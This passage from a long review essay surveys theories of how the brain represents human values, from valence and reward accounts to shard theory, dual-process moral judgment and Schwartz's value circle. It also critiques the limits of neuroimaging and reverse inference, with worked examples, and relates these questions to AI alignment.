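But adaptive value can differ from what a person values. Owning up might lose the woman a friend, and losing allies was dangerous for her ancestors, so an accurate valence signal could count against honesty. Carruthers's theory doesn't commit him to saying that she has made a mistake, since it concerns the content of valence and not what people ought to do. Still, we can't infer her values from the signal alone, even when it is working properly.

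The main rival theory, imperativism, holds that valence is a command. In Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward's version, a pleasant experience carries the instruction "more of me!" and an unpleasant one "less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Carruthers points out that if this is right and valence underlies every decision, then people make all their decisions to get certain experiences for themselves. The woman would be owning up to get rid of her guilt.

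Carruthers offers two pieces of evidence against imperativism, the view that an unpleasant experience is a command such as "less of me!" First, commands should show up near the brain regions that plan movements or keep goals active, but researchers mostly find valence signals elsewhere, in networks that include the ventral striatum, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. Second, people stare at gruesome accidents, although a command of "less of me!" should make them look away. Barlassina (2020) argues in *Beyond good and bad* that imperativism does better by Carruthers's own standards. The argument from location is not very strong, because it assumes that a region's general function reveals the content of a particular signal there. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, for example, seems to carry information about confidence as well as value.

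Carruthers also describes findings that complicate attempts to derive values from valence. For example, people who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more. If beliefs about value can change valence, the woman's belief that honesty is good may be part of why lying feels bad to her.

### Worley's model

In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Gordon Worley says he thinks Carruthers has the relationship backwards, because Carruthers explains valence in terms of value, which is more complicated. Worley also rejects the view that valence and value are the same thing, because then the brain could not compute one from the other. He proposes that the brain constructs values by combining many valence signals.

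His model starts with a human, H, and a set of possible states of the world, X. H(x) is the state x as the person perceives it. The brain contains a number of valence functions, υ₁ to υₙ, each of which responds to the perceived state with a number. Worley imagines that each one belongs to a separate control system, a mechanism that tries to keep something near a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. An aggregation function, α, then combines the numbers into one:

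π(x) = α(υ₁(H(x)), …, υₙ(H(x)))

The person prefers x to y if π(x) is greater than π(y). Suppose that three control systems matter in the case of the vase, and that α adds up their outputs:

| | Dread of the conversation | Guilt | Self-image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own up | −6 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Stay silent | 0 | −5 | −2 | −7 |

Both totals are negative, but owning up has the higher one, so the model can explain why the woman is honest without enjoying it. If α counted dread twice, though, owning up would come to −9 and she would stay silent. The same signals can produce either choice depending on α, which Worley does not specify. A researcher who picked α after seeing what she did could fit any behaviour. For the theory to make predictions, someone would have to measure the signals, estimate α from one set of choices and use it to predict others.

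Worley acknowledges that the model ranks every possible state of the world, which no finite brain could do. He also acknowledges that it describes values at a single moment and does not explain how they persist or which values would be ideal. He presents the whole proposal as a bet that neuroscience will prove the constructive account right.

He uses the model to define when a human and an AI system are aligned. If U is the AI's utility function, a number for how good each state is by its lights, the two are aligned when, for every pair of states x and y,

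π(x) ≥ π(y) if and only if U(x) ≥ U(y)

This only requires π and U to rank states in the same order, which may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose π gives three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0, while U gives them 10, 9 and 0, so the rankings match. If the human maximizes expected π, they are indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst, since both have an expected value of 5. An AI that maximizes expected U strongly prefers the middle outcome, which is worth 9 under U, while the coin toss is still worth 5.

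### Do preferences cause decisions?

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley says that some process in the brain generates decisions, and that preferences are statistical regularities in the resulting actions. People often explain a choice by citing a preference, such as saying that the woman owned up because she prefers honesty to comfort. On Worley's account, if she has told an awkward truth on eight occasions out of ten, "she prefers honesty" summarises those occasions but doesn't cause the next one. He allows one exception, because people can notice their own patterns. She might come to think of herself as honest, and that thought could influence what she does next.

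In this scheme, values are the inputs that determine what the process decides. Worley's best guess is that these inputs are valence, which he understands as feedback that a control system is getting closer to its target. Such feedback differs from a reward prediction error.

Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI alignment, objected that Worley had mixed up two levels of description. A purely physical description of a brain contains events but no actions or decisions. Calling something an action implies that the agent could have done otherwise, an idea that belongs to a description of agents. If preferences belong to a higher level than the decision process, they are patterns that help someone model the same events in different terms, so they come neither before nor after decisions. Another reader compared this to a computer running a video game. The movement of electric charge doesn't come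 first and cause the game, because "charge is moving" and "the game is running" may describe the same physical event.

Steiner accepted that the brain plausibly computes valence as a single currency and uses it to rate most decisions, but he denied that this makes valence the same as human values. The word "values" already refers to things like tastes, intentions and preferences, and he thought an AI should learn those at the level where people talk about them.

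Worley conceded that his model was a first pass with a lot of hand-waving. He replied that understanding values is partly a neuroscience problem, because the higher level is meaningful but not sufficient. Steiner seems right about causation. If a preference is just a pattern in decisions, it can't be a separate event that follows them. But Worley could drop his claim about causal order and keep his reason for studying the brain, which is that behaviour doesn't reveal every preference. The woman may never have had to choose between honesty and her job, but a good model of how she makes decisions might predict which she would choose.

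### Desires and reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) ties what people want to the reward system more directly. It treats motivation and pleasure as typical effects of desire rather than as desire itself. Schroeder argues that someone desires an outcome for its own sake if her brain treats that outcome as a reward, meaning that representing it helps drive the signal the brain uses for reward learning. The woman could therefore want to be honest while dreading it. In this theory, she wants honesty itself rather than the signal, even though the signal makes it true that she wants honesty.

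Recording dopamine neurons would not easily confirm this, because they also respond to cues that predict a reward. A burst of dopamine when the woman tells the truth could mean that honesty itself is a reward for her, or only that honesty has usually led to something else she wants, such as approval. Researchers would have to take away the approval and see whether the response continued.

The difference matters for how AI systems should treat people. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considered whether AI systems should promote whatever human reward functions reward. He found some reason to believe that this would help people lead good lives, but he thought it considerably uncertain because psychologists and philosophers have not settled what human reward functions are like. If the woman's brain treats honesty itself as a reward, an AI that promoted her rewards would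 help her be honest. If it rewards only her friends' approval, the AI might help her lie and blame the cat.

Kaj Sotala proposed in 2016 that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function by carrying a feeling that varies with context. A value function estimates future reward, whereas a reward function specifies the reward itself. On this account, the idea of honesty would feel good to someone because honesty has tended to lead to good things, even if it brings nothing good this time.

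Sotala wanted a theory that could explain how people extend their values to new situations, which he thought a fixed utility function could not do. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, it was unclear whether landowners could forbid flights. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. People could apply the feelings they already had about property and travel to the new case, even though they had no existing ranking of outcomes that covered it.

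If the feeling encodes expected reward, it should fade when honesty is no longer rewarded. Suppose the thought of confessing has a stored value of 5, each confession turns out to be worth −1 overall, and the woman's brain moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards each result. The value falls to 3.8 after one confession, 2.84 after two, and below zero after nine. If she is still confessing after twenty, either she is getting a reward the researchers have not counted, such as relief from guilt, or her honesty doesn't depend on the stored value.

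### Valence as a control signal

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives valence a larger role than any of these writers do. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he defines it as a signal that determines whether the brain keeps a thought. A thought with positive valence persists and may lead to action, while the brain discards a thought with negative valence and looks for another. Byrnes distinguishes valence from pleasure. Someone who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater may not enjoy the climb, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence. His valence is closer to Berridge's "wanting", whereas Carruthers describes valence as the pleasant or unpleasant aspect of a state, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

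*[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* presents valence as the material from which the brain makes all its judgments about what is good or what to do. Byrnes compares it to atoms in bacteria. Nobody can understand bacteria without atoms, but someone who knows about atoms still has most of the biology to learn. Valence ultimately comes from innate drives, such as the drives to avoid pain, eat when hungry and be liked. A learning process then spreads it to other thoughts. If opening an app often leads to a pleasing notification, the thought of opening the app gains valence too.

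Being honest can also be part of how someone likes to see herself. Byrnes says that a plan that fits this self-image gets only a marginal boost, and that other aspects of the plan are often more prominent in her mind. The woman might think of owning up as "being straight with my friend" or as "an hour of embarrassment". In his theory these are different thoughts with different valences, and the act has no valence apart from them. This is a problem for Worley's model, which gives each perceived state one number. To account for it, H(x) would have to include how she happens to be thinking about x.

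Byrnes thinks the question of what values are is mostly about definitions. He prefers to ask people what their values are and write down the answer. Their answers depend heavily on how they want to see themselves, because someone who says "I value honesty" is thinking largely about how the words will sound. So a person can sincerely value honesty, in this sense, and still lie often. Byrnes would expect her to feel bad about lying, deny it, make excuses or avoid the subject. If she did none of these, he would conclude that honesty was not one of her values.

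### Values that depart from reward

A reader of *Values, Valence, and Alignment* objected that even if valence trained people's values, people do not aim at valence. Most people don't want a drug that would maximise some signal in their brains, although someone raised on the drug might want nothing else. The reader concluded that "we aren't valence-optimizers" and that refusing the drug is a perfectly valid human preference. To find such preferences, researchers would have to go back to studying behaviour, which is hard to interpret. Worley answered that a detailed model of the brain would at least let them make smaller assumptions.

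Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a similar idea in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They assume that much of the brain starts out roughly blank, that it learns to predict its inputs, and that reward strengthens whatever mental activity came just before it. When a baby happens to grab some juice, the sugar strengthens the computations that led to the grab. These computations become active again when juice is nearby, and they can influence longer plans as the child learns more about the world. Pope and Turner call such a set of computations a shard and think of a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

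The woman might have acquired an honesty shard as a child, when her parents praised her for telling the truth. Now it influences her whenever she recognises a chance to deceive a friend, even when she expects no praise. The theory also explains why people would refuse to have their reward systems stimulated directly. Their existing shards steer them towards friends or honesty, and a life of stimulation contains neither. Later rewards can still reshape a shard, so on this theory twenty miserable confessions could eventually weaken the woman's honesty, though perhaps slowly if they resembled few of the situations in which she had learned it.

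Beren Millidge gives culture a larger role. In *The computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that human values are largely linguistic concepts that people learn from the language and behaviour around them, and that these concepts are only loosely connected to innate rewards. Someone learns what "honest" means much as she learns what "furniture" means, from many examples, few of which reward her. She also learns that people around her admire honesty. This could explain how people come to care about things that no innate drive could recognise, such as academic integrity. It is less clear how a concept could motivate someone to endure an awful conversation. Millidge's answer relies on associations between concepts and feelings, which makes this part of his theory similar to those of Sotala and Byrnes.

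Another reason to separate values from reward is that people's values may help determine what they learn from rewards. A reward is a single number that arrives at a certain time, and it doesn't indicate which feature of the situation earned it. When the woman says nothing about the vase, she could count this as "lying", "keeping quiet" or "sparing my friend's feelings", and the category she uses affects what she learns from the result. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues against identifying values closely with features of reward systems. In its account, several independent sources help people build and revise the categories that divide up the possibilities they choose between, and a person's explicit values, together with what she expects to happen, could in principle produce these categories.

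John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest yet another relationship in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They propose that the brain treats reward as evidence about a person's values, much as it treats light reaching the eyes as evidence about objects. Suppose the woman is unsure whether she values honesty for its own sake, and gives it a probability of 0.5. Then she owns up and feels relieved. If she would have an 80% chance of feeling relief if she does value honesty and 40% if she doesn't, the probability rises to

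(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

But if she had taken a pill that makes relief 90% likely either way, the feeling would give her no information and the probability would stay at 0.5. People often treat a good mood this way when they know it came from a drug.

The proposal makes sense of the idea that someone can be wrong about her own values. But while light is evidence about objects that exist whether or not anyone sees them, it isn't obvious what fact about the woman a reward could be evidence of. Wentworth and Lorell later compared values to Harry Potter, whom people can be right or wrong about even though he doesn't exist. This comparison may describe how the brain keeps track of values, but it doesn't identify anything besides that tracking for a neuroscientist to look for.

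### Observations that would favour each theory

Some of these theories are compatible. For example, reward could train shards while valence determines which of a person's thoughts persist. But the theories lead to different expectations about the woman and the vase.

| Theory | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Valence represents value | She refuses a pill that would remove her guilt about staying silent, because the friend would still believe a lie |
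| Valence commands more or less of an experience | She takes the pill and stops caring whether the friend knows |
| The brain builds values by aggregating valence | One fixed rule for combining her valence signals predicts her honesty in new situations better than her past behaviour does |
| To desire something is to treat it as a reward | Telling the truth drives reward learning even when she expects no approval or relief |
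| Values encode expected reward | Her good feeling about honesty fades at the rate at which honesty stops paying |
| Valence controls which thoughts persist | Changing how she thinks about the same confession changes the signal, and her choice changes with it |
| Values are shards | She is honest in situations like those in which she learned honesty, and less so in unfamiliar ones with the same rewards |
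| Values are mainly cultural concepts | A new word or argument changes what she will own up to, without any new reward |
| Reward is evidence about values | She gives a feeling less weight once she learns that a drug caused it |

A single result would rarely settle the question. Refusing the pill fits shard theory as well as it fits Carruthers's view, and an imperativist could say that the thought of taking it is an experience the person wants less of. A change in someone's values after hearing an argument might come from new associations with old rewards.

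Byrnes's theory is especially hard to test through behaviour. He writes that the claim that people do something exactly when it has positive valence should feel "almost tautological". If the woman owned up, something must have motivated her, and he counts that motivation as positive valence whatever it was. He accepts that one could still deny that the brain has a signal with the properties he describes. To test the theory, someone would therefore have to find the signal, then show that changing it changes which thoughts she keeps.

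## Do moral judgments and general principles come from distinct systems?

The woman who broke the vase makes at least two kinds of value judgment. She thinks it would be wrong to let her friend go on blaming the cat, and she holds a general principle that people should be honest. Byrnes would trace both to the same signal. Many researchers who study moral judgment instead start from the idea that separate brain systems can favour different answers to the same moral question. There is reasonable evidence for at least two such systems, although the best-known early behavioural evidence turned out to be mistaken. Researchers know much less about general principles, because only a few small studies have looked for them in the brain.

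### The trolley and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You can hit a switch that turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say you should. Now suppose you are on a footbridge above the track, next to a large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people say you shouldn't, although one person would again die instead of five.

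Philosophers have struggled to justify the difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track happens to be in the way. But suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Turning the trolley now uses that person too, yet most people still approve.

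Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, asked why people respond so differently to the two cases without being able to find a principle that separates them. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of hitting a switch.

The researchers used 60 dilemmas because two would not have produced a usable signal in a scanner. They called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, other than by deflecting an existing threat. Pushing the stranger met these conditions, as did taking one person's organs to save five others. Turning the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet did not. The set also included non-moral questions, such as whether to travel by bus or train. In each of two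 experiments, nine students read all 60 dilemmas and judged whether each action was appropriate.

Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other dilemmas in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion. They produced less activity in parietal areas linked to working memory. In the second experiment, participants took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, while the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Greene and colleagues compared this to the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green because they can't help reading the word. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger would likewise have to overcome an automatic response.

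The claim about emotion relied on reverse inference, which means inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region. The same regions are often active when people think about themselves or about what others are thinking, and a story about pushing a man off a bridge encourages both. In an additional test with five of the participants, reading emotional words did not significantly activate these regions. This makes it unlikely that the wording of the dilemmas caused the effect, but it also makes "emotional" a less certain description of the regions' activity. The scanner also could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, which is prominent in research on economic choice.

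A second imaging study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), examined difficult personal dilemmas more closely. When participants approved of harming one person to save more people, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active than when they disapproved. This region, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, is involved in deliberate control of thought.

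Greene's dual-process theory combines the two findings. Automatic emotional responses drive judgments that he calls characteristically deontological, such as the judgment that it is wrong to kill one person to save several. Controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian judgments, which favour the action with the best overall result. The labels describe the judgments, not the person's philosophy, so someone can make a utilitarian judgment without having heard of utilitarianism.

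### Are utilitarian judgments slower?

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, reanalysed the 2001 reaction times by dilemma. Some of the personal dilemmas described harms with no good reason behind them. Participants rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for rejections.

For example, suppose ten people face a hard dilemma, and five approve of the harm while five reject it, each taking 6 seconds. The same ten people then read about a pointless killing, and all of them reject it in 3 seconds. The average approval takes 6 seconds, but the average rejection takes (5 × 6 + 10 × 3) / 15 = 4 seconds. Approving seems to take two seconds longer, even though both answers to the hard dilemma took the same time. When McGuire and colleagues considered only the dilemmas with a real conflict, the difference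 in response times disappeared.

In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), Greene accepted that the reaction times from 2001 gave his theory no support. But he cited a 2008 experiment by his group that used only dilemmas with a real conflict. When participants did another mental task at the same time, they took longer to make utilitarian judgments, but not deontological ones. He also argued that the theory does not depend on his definition of "personal", which was only a first guess at what makes the footbridge dilemma different. The emotional response might depend on physical contact or an intention to harm, he argued, and there would still be two processes.

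This left Greene with a puzzle, because utilitarian judgments should usually take longer if they need controlled reasoning. His 2008 data suggested that the difference in speed depends on the person. Without the extra task, people who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers, while people who rarely did gave them more slowly.

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested more directly whether people correct an initial deontological response. In four studies, participants first answered under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then had unlimited time to reconsider. More than 70% of those whose final answer was utilitarian had given that answer the first time, so most of them had evidently not corrected an initial deontological response.

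The result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the utilitarian answer normally arrives second, although time pressure and a memory task don't prevent all reasoning, and people can quickly see that five is more than one. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticised assumptions shared by models that contrast fast intuition with slow deliberation, and proposed that a moral dilemma sets two intuitions against each other. In an earlier paper, *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (2020), he objected to the assumption that the deliberate answer must be correct.

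Greene has since accepted that neither answer seems to be reliably faster, but he still thinks they come from different processes. His main evidence is that damage to different parts of the brain seems to shift people's judgments in opposite directions. Giving up the claim about speed changes the theory substantially, because something else must now distinguish the two processes.

### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

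In 2013, the psychologist Fiery Cushman suggested another way to distinguish the two systems, in which one assigns value to actions and the other to outcomes. The first is the habitual controller, which keeps a well-trained rat pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. On Cushman's account, people also store a negative value for actions like shoving someone, after years in which such actions led to punishment or another child's tears. The second is the goal-directed controller, which works out what an action would cause and how good that would be.

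Suppose each life counts for 1, so that killing one person to save five is worth 4 more than doing nothing. Suppose also that pushing someone has a stored value of −6, and that hitting a switch has none.

| Action | Stored value of the action | Value of the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the switch | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Hit the switch, with the looped track | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Push the stranger | −6 | +4 | −2 |

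The totals match most people's judgments in all three cases, including the looped track, which was difficult for the philosophers to explain. The account does not simply oppose emotion to reason, since the outcome system has to assign value to lives in order to count them. It also allows the utilitarian answer to be quick, because the outcomes in a trolley case are easy to compare.

As with Worley's model, though, someone who picks the numbers after seeing people's answers can fit almost any pattern of answers. If pushing had a stored value of −3, the total would be +1, and the theory would predict that most people approve of pushing. The theory therefore needs a separate measure of how much people dislike the action itself.

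Cushman and others have tried to provide one. In an experiment published in 2012, people pretended to do violent things, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. They knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same. Like the rat's behaviour, the response persists when the bad outcome is absent. In 2014 Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how much it would upset them to perform harmless but unpleasant actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and to witness other people's pain. Across four experiments, dislike of the actions predicted condemnation of harm in moral dilemmas better than distress at the pain did.

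These experiments support the claim that people value actions separately from outcomes, but they don't show that the aversion comes from past punishment. In 2016, Alisabeth Ayars pointed out that little evidence supported a central prediction of the theory, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. She also objected that people learn to avoid many actions without thinking them wrong. A child who burns her hand on a stove learns not to touch it, but she doesn't come to think that touching it is immoral. A stored negative value may contribute to the judgment that pushing the stranger is wrong, but something else must make it a moral judgment.

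### Is moral judgment one kind of thing?

Most of these dilemmas are about killing, but people also condemn cheating, betrayal, disrespect for authority and acts they find degrading. According to moral foundations theory, such judgments come from several partly separate systems, and people differ in how much weight they give to each. If the theory is right, we may learn little from trolley cases about why the woman thinks it is wrong to deceive her friend.

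Frederic Hopp and colleagues looked for these systems in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (2023). They scanned 64 people reading short descriptions of different kinds of moral wrong and of breaches of social convention. The moral wrongs as a group produced more activity than the breaches of convention in regions that people use to think about other minds. The researchers could also distinguish one kind of wrong from another by the detailed pattern of activity across the cortex. Participants' responses depended partly on whether they were liberal or conservative.

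A single system can produce distinct patterns, just as a television screen shows each letter of the alphabet with a different pattern of pixels. Stories about injuries also make readers picture different things from stories about betrayal, so some of the patterns may reflect the content of the stories rather than how people judged them. The study is good evidence that the brain distinguishes kinds of wrongdoing, but weaker evidence that it has a separate system for judging each kind.

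Thalia Wheatley and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Hopp's co-authors, had already argued in *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014) that moral judgments do not form a unified kind. They considered six features that might unite moral judgments: content, feeling, force, form, function and brain mechanism. They concluded that none of these was both common to all moral judgments and unique to them. For example, an account based on harm leaves out judgments that condemn a harmless act as disgusting or disloyal. They recommended studying smaller, carefully defined groups of judgments.

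Victor Kumar defended the opposite view in *Moral judgment as a natural kind* (2015). He argues that when people judge something morally wrong, they typically think it is seriously wrong, wrong in other places too, wrong whatever the authorities say, and wrong as a matter of fact rather than taste. For example, a child may think that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would be wrong even with permission.

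These features don't always occur together. In a 2007 study by Daniel Kelly and others, people were much more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened three centuries ago, when whipping was common and legal, than if it happened today. Kumar's theory allows some exceptions because it only requires the features to occur together reliably, much as most birds fly.

The dispute affects how to interpret a correlation between brain activity and moral judgments. Suppose activity in some brain region rises by 1 unit for every extra point of wrongness people assign to a harmful act, but doesn't change with how wrong they think a disloyal act is. If the ratings of both kinds of act have the same average and spread, a study that uses equal numbers of each will find an increase of about 0.5 per point, while a study in which nine acts in ten are harmful will find about 0.9.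 Both figures depend on the mix of acts, and neither describes how the region responds to either kind. A researcher who believed in a single "moral wrongness signal" might take the difference as a failure to replicate.

Even if Kumar is right, the brain may not have such a signal. He describes a unity in how people think about the act they are judging, and several different mechanisms could produce judgments with the same features, just as gears and transistors can both add. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's advice therefore seems sensible for experiments whichever side is right about the philosophy.

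### Looking for principles in the brain

General principles raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a principle such as benevolence applies to a wide variety of acts. Most imaging studies of principles use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 model, which distinguishes ten types of value. Each type serves as a guiding principle across many situations, unlike the subjective value of an apple, which changes with hunger.

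Schwartz arranges the types of value in a circle. Benevolence and universalism, which concern other people's welfare, are opposite power and achievement. Stimulation and self-direction, which favour change, are opposite tradition, conformity and security. Hedonism lies between achievement and stimulation. Neighbouring values tend to support each other, while opposite values tend to conflict. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, will find it easier to be creative than to preserve old customs.

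In an early imaging study, *The neural basis of human social values* (2009), Roland Zahn and colleagues had participants imagine acting towards another person in ways that honoured or violated a value such as generosity, or imagine that person acting towards them. Activity at the front of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, increased with the amount of detail in the concept, whoever was acting. Activity in other regions varied with the emotion. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was active during both pride and guilt, while anger at another person's behaviour involved regions further to the side. Zahn and colleagues concluded that a social value combines a stable concept with feelings that depend on the context. On this view, the woman would use the same concept of honesty when she feels guilty about her own lie and when she is angry about someone else's.

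In *Neural evidence of motivational conflict between social values* (2017), Leszkowicz, Linden and colleagues tested Schwartz's circle more directly. They showed 23 people pairs of values and asked which was more important as a guiding principle in their lives. Choosing between similar values, such as wealth and success, took an average of 2.15 seconds, compared with 1.96 seconds for opposing values, such as curiosity and stability. The similar pairs also produced more activity in several brain regions associated with conflict, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

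Similar values produce more conflict than opposing ones. Someone who cares a lot about curiosity usually cares less about stability, so that choice is easy, whereas wealth and success may matter to her about equally. But then the result resembles an ordinary choice between snacks, which is harder when they are worth 9 and 8 to her than when they are worth 9 and 2. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate conflict from difficulty in this task. The study supports Schwartz's predictions about which values people find hard to rank, but a brain with no special arrangement for values would produce the same result if close choices were harder.

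*Neural coding of human values*, a later study by Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues, removed the choice. Participants saw one value at a time, thought about it for three seconds and then rated its importance from 1 to 5. Values concerned with others' welfare produced more activity in the dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex than values concerned with one's own interests. The researchers found no difference between values that favour change and those that favour stability, or between any one of the ten types and the other nine.

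Part of this difference lies in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity often tracks how much people value snacks and money. Participants rated values like benevolence as more important than values like power, but the researchers found no region where activity during the three seconds of thought also varied with these ratings. The difference may reflect what people were thinking about, such as friends in need, rather than how much they cared. With usable scans from only 22 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of importance. It also doesn't provide independent support for the 2017 study, because the two samples match in size, sex ratio, average age and age range, and were probably the same people.

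### From principles to behaviour

In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz reported that the principles people endorse predict their behaviour much better for some values than for others. People who valued stimulation or tradition were considerably more likely to behave accordingly, but valuing benevolence or achievement was only weakly related to the matching behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure hides the influence of some values. If nearly everyone helps their friends because people expect it, helping is a poor guide to who values benevolence most. A single act can also serve several values, as when someone gives to charity both out of concern for others and to improve her reputation.

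In *Generating value(s)*, Brosch, Coppin and colleagues (2011) measured values, real decisions and brain activity in the same 19 people. Each participant chose a charity and then accepted or rejected 100 proposals for dividing points worth real money. Some proposals gave the participant one point, while others took one point from the participant and gave two to the charity. After the scan, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to calculate how strongly each person favoured self-interest over the welfare of others.

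Participants who scored higher on self-interest accepted fewer costly donations (a correlation of −0.51). They also had a stronger response in the ventral striatum, one of the areas most consistently linked to reward, when they received money for themselves. People who gave more had less striatal activity while considering costly donations and more activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people. Brosch and colleagues suggested that giving may have felt like a financial loss, and that generous participants may have given because they thought harder about the charity's needs. They therefore questioned whether selfish and altruistic choices use a common currency.

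The brain results are suggestive, but they come from comparisons among 19 people within regions the researchers picked in advance. They don't show that a stronger striatal response makes a given person more selfish. In a separate task, the same study found a link between openness to change and dorsal striatum activity when people held back a habitual key press. Leszkowicz and colleagues did not find a matching difference when people thought about values, though their task involved no action or reward.

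The correlation with behaviour is also uncertain. In a sample of 19, a correlation of −0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to −0.78, so the true relationship could be very weak or quite strong. The order of the tasks may also have strengthened the correlation, because someone who had just turned down most of the donations might have rated helpfulness as less important in order to seem consistent.

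Even if the correlation of −0.51 is exactly right, a person's self-interest score doesn't predict their choices very well. Participants accepted 41% of the costly donations on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The correlation accounts for about 26% of the variance, so using the score to predict someone's acceptance rate would reduce the typical error from 40 points to about 34.

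## How reliable are the measured correlations?

The link between selfishness and the striatum was found in 19 people, and many of the other imaging studies described so far are about as small. Larger samples would not solve some of the other problems. Suppose the woman lies in a scanner thinking about the broken vase, and her ventromedial prefrontal cortex becomes active. A researcher might conclude that she is weighing up how much honesty is worth to her. The more often that region is active when people aren't valuing anything, the weaker that conclusion is.

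### From brain activity to a mental process

This researcher is making a reverse inference. *Functional differentiation in the human ventromedial frontal lobe* contrasts this with forward inference, which concerns the probability of seeing activity in a region when a known mental process is taking place. Most experiments provide the forward kind, because researchers give people a task that involves valuation and check which regions respond. Bayes' rule connects the two:

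P(V | A) = P(A | V) × P(V) / [P(A | V) × P(V) + P(A | not V) × P(not V)]

V means that the person is valuing something, and A means that the region is active. Suppose the region is active in 60% of tasks that involve valuation and 30% of tasks that don't, and that valuation is as likely as not beforehand. Then

P(V | A) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The activity raises the probability of valuation from 50% to about 67%, leaving a one in three chance that she isn't valuing anything. If the region were active in every valuation task, the probability would rise to only 77%. But if the region were active in just 5% of the other tasks, the probability would rise to 92%. Activity in a region that rarely responds to anything else is therefore better evidence of valuation than activity in one that always responds to value.

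Bartra and colleagues' figure of 56% for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is just one of the numbers this calculation requires. Their meta-analysis included only studies of valuation, so it can't show how often the region is active during other tasks.

The starting probability depends on the task, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out. If the woman is choosing between snacks, the researcher might already be 90% sure that she is valuing them, and the activity would raise this only to 95%. When she thinks about the vase, she might be picturing her friend's face or remembering the crash rather than valuing the vase. If the starting probability that she is valuing it is 20%, the activity raises it to 33%, so the researcher would still probably be wrong to conclude that she is.

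Researchers have made this mistake with other regions. Many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until later work found that effort without conflict activates the same area. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* notes that the amygdala responds reliably to pictures of fearful faces, but also to learning, surprise and attention. Greene's dual-process theory faces the same objection. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* cites Klein's conclusion that scans of regions with many functions are "an extremely weak test" of the theory.

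Some reverse inferences are still informative, as *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues in its discussion of the anterior cingulate. If brain activity is twice as likely during valuation as otherwise, it is some evidence of valuation. Researchers can strengthen the inference by comparing many kinds of task. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does this by pooling studies and testing whether brain activity predicts which mental processes a task involves. But the range of tasks limits what the comparison can show. If none of the studies asked people to think about a friend's feelings, for example, the pooled data can't distinguish that from valuing honesty.

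### Predicting in both directions

Most studies of value use a person's judgments to predict their brain activity. Learning someone's values from a scan requires predicting their judgments from the activity instead. The correlation is the same in both directions, but a correlation strong enough to locate a signal can still be too weak to reveal what the person prefers.

Suppose a woman rates 100 foods, and activity in one region of her brain has a correlation of 0.3 with her ratings. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance in only about one in 400 experiments, so the region probably does track something related to her ratings. If both measures follow a normal distribution, guessing that she prefers whichever of two foods produced more activity would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

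A computer program that combines signals from many regions may predict her ratings better. But if it does so by detecting sweetness, it won't help predict whether she will own up about the vase.

### Seventy analyses of the same scans

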